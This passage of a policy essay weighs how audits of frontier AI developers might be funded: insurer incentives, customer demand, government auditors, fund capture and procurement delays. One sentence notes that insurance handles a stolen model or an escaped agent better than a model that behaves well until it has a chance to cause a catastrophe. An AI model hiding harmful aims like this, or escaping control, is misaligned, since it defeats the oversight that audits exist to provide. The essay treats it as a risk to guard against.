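| Chance per year | 5% | 0.1% |
| Total harm | $100 million | $1 trillion |
| Expected harm per year | $5 million | $1 billion |
| Most the insurer would pay | $100 million | $1 billion |
| **Insurer's expected payment per year** | **$5 million** | **$1 million** |

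An audit that halved both risks would save society $2.5 million a year from ordinary accidents and $500 million a year from catastrophes. It would save the insurer the same $2.5 million from ordinary accidents but only $500,000 from catastrophes. Because the insurer would gain five times as much from auditing for ordinary accidents, it would choose that audit if it could buy only one, even though auditing for catastrophes would save society far more.

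Weil accepts this limit. For the most extreme risks, he writes, an insurer would have no more at stake than a paid auditor. He wants insurers to disclose their risk assessments and be liable for false ones, and he wants public oversight of risks that premiums don't reflect. Developers could share larger losses, as American nuclear operators already share the cost of a serious reactor accident. He argues that measures against insurable losses, such as better security and containment, would also reduce catastrophic risk. This is plausible for a stolen model or an escaped agent, but less so for a model that behaves well until it has a chance to cause a catastrophe.

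The insurer also has to sell its policy to the developer it is assessing. If the developer can choose its insurer, it will look for a low premium and easy conditions. Unlike a rating agency or a paid auditor, an insurer that is too lenient will eventually pay for it in claims. But a harsh audit that raises the premium could lose the customer this year, while serious AI accidents may be rare enough for a lenient insurer to collect premiums for years before it learns of its mistake. The staff who won the contract may have left by then.

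Insurers also have no stake in losses they refuse to cover. Trout (2026) reports in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that some insurers have started to exclude AI risks, leaving room for specialists and start-ups. Brundage and colleagues want governments to decide quickly on insurers' requests for these exclusions, and to require frontier developers that sell to the state to carry explicit cover for AI risks. Without such a requirement, a developer could avoid a strict insurer by going uninsured.

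Some supporters of this idea have an interest in it. Trout works for the AI Underwriting Company, though he did his research before he joined and without its money. He co-wrote Brundage and colleagues' proposal with many others, including Weil and Rajiv Dattani. The paper lists Dattani under the same insurer, and he is also on METR's board, as Bak-Coleman (2026) points out in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*. If the AI Underwriting Company paid METR to examine a developer, METR would have a tie to the insurer instead of the developer. That could well be an improvement, but readers would still need to know about it.

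Insurers are a better fit for ordinary commercial AI. A hiring tool or a customer service chatbot can cause frequent losses that are small enough for an insurer to pay, so the insurer can soon tell from the claims whether the auditors are any good. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018, according to Weil, and underwriters at Lloyd's now cover some losses from chatbot errors.

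### Business customers as buyers of audits

Large customers could also demand audits. Brundage expects some companies that use AI in critical work to make an audit a condition of purchase, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. A bank, for example, would want a reliable assessment of whether a model will leak its customers' data.

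The bank has less reason to pay for research into whether the same model could help someone build a weapon, because other people would suffer most of the harm. Weil makes this point about customer demand in general. Manufacturers still pay Underwriters Laboratories for serious tests because the person who buys a toaster is usually the one it might burn, whereas much of the danger from frontier AI falls on people who didn't buy it.

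Customers also benefit from audits that other customers pay for, so each has a reason to wait. A hundred hospitals could split the cost of a $1 million audit for $10,000 each, but if the report were public, any hospital could read it for free. If they kept it private, the public would learn nothing from it. Kalkar and colleagues add that companies that adopt AI rarely have the developer's internal information, which an auditor needs to look beyond the finished product. An association of hospitals or banks would have more bargaining power and could split the cost among its members.

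### Audits by government staff

A government can employ its own auditors instead of relying on the market. Stein and colleagues compared nine ways of auditing high-risk industries, mostly in the United States. Public bodies were more involved where the possible harm was severe or uncertain, the checks were expensive and the information was sensitive. They did much of the auditing in aviation safety and nuclear cybersecurity, but left most of the auditing of radio equipment and company accounts to private firms.

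Stein and colleagues distinguish three kinds of outside auditor. Government staff answer to the public and can get security clearances, but a government can't expand its workforce quickly. Private auditors appointed by a public body have a reason to do good work because they want the government to choose them again, but slow tendering can delay them. Auditors chosen by the audited company are the most flexible but have the strongest reason to be lenient. These are idealised types, and Stein and colleagues acknowledge that many publicly appointed auditors currently have conflicts of interest, for example because they also do consulting.

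The study recommends splitting audits between government staff and private firms. Government staff would take part directly in the most dangerous tests of frontier models, especially those that need access to a model's inner workings or touch on national security. Private firms under public supervision would audit company governance and most security practices, and run standard tests that need only a model's answers. This seems sensible because it puts scarce public staff where a private auditor's conflict of interest could do the most harm. The study shows how industries have divided the work, but it did not measure whether the nine systems worked. It assumes that a good match between auditor and risk produces better audits.

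Stein and colleagues roughly estimate that such a public body might need hundreds of staff in a jurisdiction as large as the United States or the European Union. They scaled the estimate to an American generative AI industry worth $25 billion in 2024, so the same method would now give a higher number. Brundage and colleagues put the UK AI Security Institute's yearly funding at £66 million (about $89 million), enough for more than 100 technical staff alongside its other costs. Public auditors in other industries earn less. Stein and colleagues give $122,000 as the salary of an American nuclear cybersecurity analyst, less than half of METR's minimum for technical staff.

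Public employment does not guarantee a good audit. *Outsider Oversight* describes how the US standards institute NIST tested facial recognition software for years without measuring differences between racial groups. It started only after outsiders published their own audit, and in 2019 it found that errors could be up to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for those of white men. The FDA has largely relied on companies' own benchmarks to review medical AI. Both agencies missed things because they lacked the right methods or expertise, which more money can only partly fix. Dependence on company fees does not explain these failures.

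### Capture, politics and slow procurement

If a fund or regulator chooses the auditor, companies can put pressure on that body instead. The risk is greatest in a voluntary fund, because a large contributor can threaten to leave. If four companies each provide a quarter of the money, the administrator knows that losing one would mean dismissing staff and cancelling audits, so a company can influence the choice of auditor without asking for a particular one. Multi-year commitments would weaken the threat of leaving, and a compulsory levy would largely remove it.

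Brundage and colleagues propose that their planned oversight body have many board members from outside both AI and auditing, and that it draw its money from several sources. Both protections would suit a fund equally well. The industry advice that Koivula and Tlaie describe is useful on technical methods, but contributors to the fund should have no vote on who audits whom.

A levy or a government audit team is more exposed to politics. In 2025, the US House of Representatives voted to abolish the PCAOB and give its work to the SEC, but the final budget law did not include the measure. CNBC reported in October 2026 that President Trump had praised AI executives' "tremendous self-policing" and signalled that he would leave the companies alone. A federal auditor that answered to him might be unwilling to embarrass the developers even if it was independent of them. Governments also buy AI systems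 and want their own companies to beat foreign rivals. Brundage and colleagues would let several governments appoint and remove members of the oversight body, which would make it harder for any one government to control.

Slow procurement could also ruin an audit. The AI Safety Fund called for proposals in late 2024 and announced the recipients in December 2025. Some may have received money earlier, but a developer preparing to release a model will not wait close to a year. Stein and colleagues suggest framework agreements, in which a public body approves auditors and settles their terms in advance so that it could send in a team within days.

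Guaranteed work at a fixed fee can also make auditors lazy. If the company can't dismiss them and the fund doesn't check their work, they can collect the fee for a superficial test. Legal duties can make the company lazy too. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when an assessment exists only to satisfy the law.

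Checking a sample of audits takes far fewer people than doing every audit. The re-checks in Gujarat covered only a fifth of the readings. Weil therefore goes too far in objecting that a government able to catch lenient auditors would need so much expertise that it could do the audits itself. The objection is more convincing for frontier AI, where a second team would need the same rare skills and the same access. Brundage and colleagues suggest measuring how often different auditors reach the same conclusion from the same evidence. A fund could start by measuring this for the parts of an audit that a second team can repeat cheaply, and pay more to auditors whose results the second team confirms.

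### Progress by the end of 2026

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues listed several alternative payment models but recommended none, because there is little evidence on how well they work. They thought payment by insurers or regulators deserved particular attention. They called for urgent research and wanted progress by the end of 2026.

Most of the progress so far consists of proposals. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, wants companies and governments to pool money for evaluators, and Jefferson Public Radio reported in October that Anthropic had endorsed the idea. In November, Kalkar and colleagues published their plan for collecting and distributing such money. But as of early December, no pooled fund for audits of frontier developers appeared to be operating, and Anthropic was still paying Accenture directly.

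Lawmakers have moved faster on licensing auditors than on deciding how they are paid. California's SB 813, signed in September, lets the state designate independent verification organisations but doesn't require anyone to hire them. Connecticut can approve up to five under a pilot programme. In Congress, the proposed FRONTIER AI Act would require licensed organisations to assess large frontier developers every six months. Weil expects developers to select and pay the verifiers under such schemes. If so, licensing would exclude the worst auditors but still let a developer look for the most lenient of the rest.

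California's governor also asked a group of experts to report in November on whether to require embedded evaluators and set standards for an adequate audit. Jefferson Public Radio's account of their task does not mention payment.

A developer could test central selection without waiting for a law. Anthropic, for example, could give an outside body the money for its next audit and agree in advance to admit whichever qualified team that body chose. A single audit would show whether a frontier developer is willing to open its systems to an auditor it did not pick, but it would provide little evidence about whether central selection makes findings stricter.
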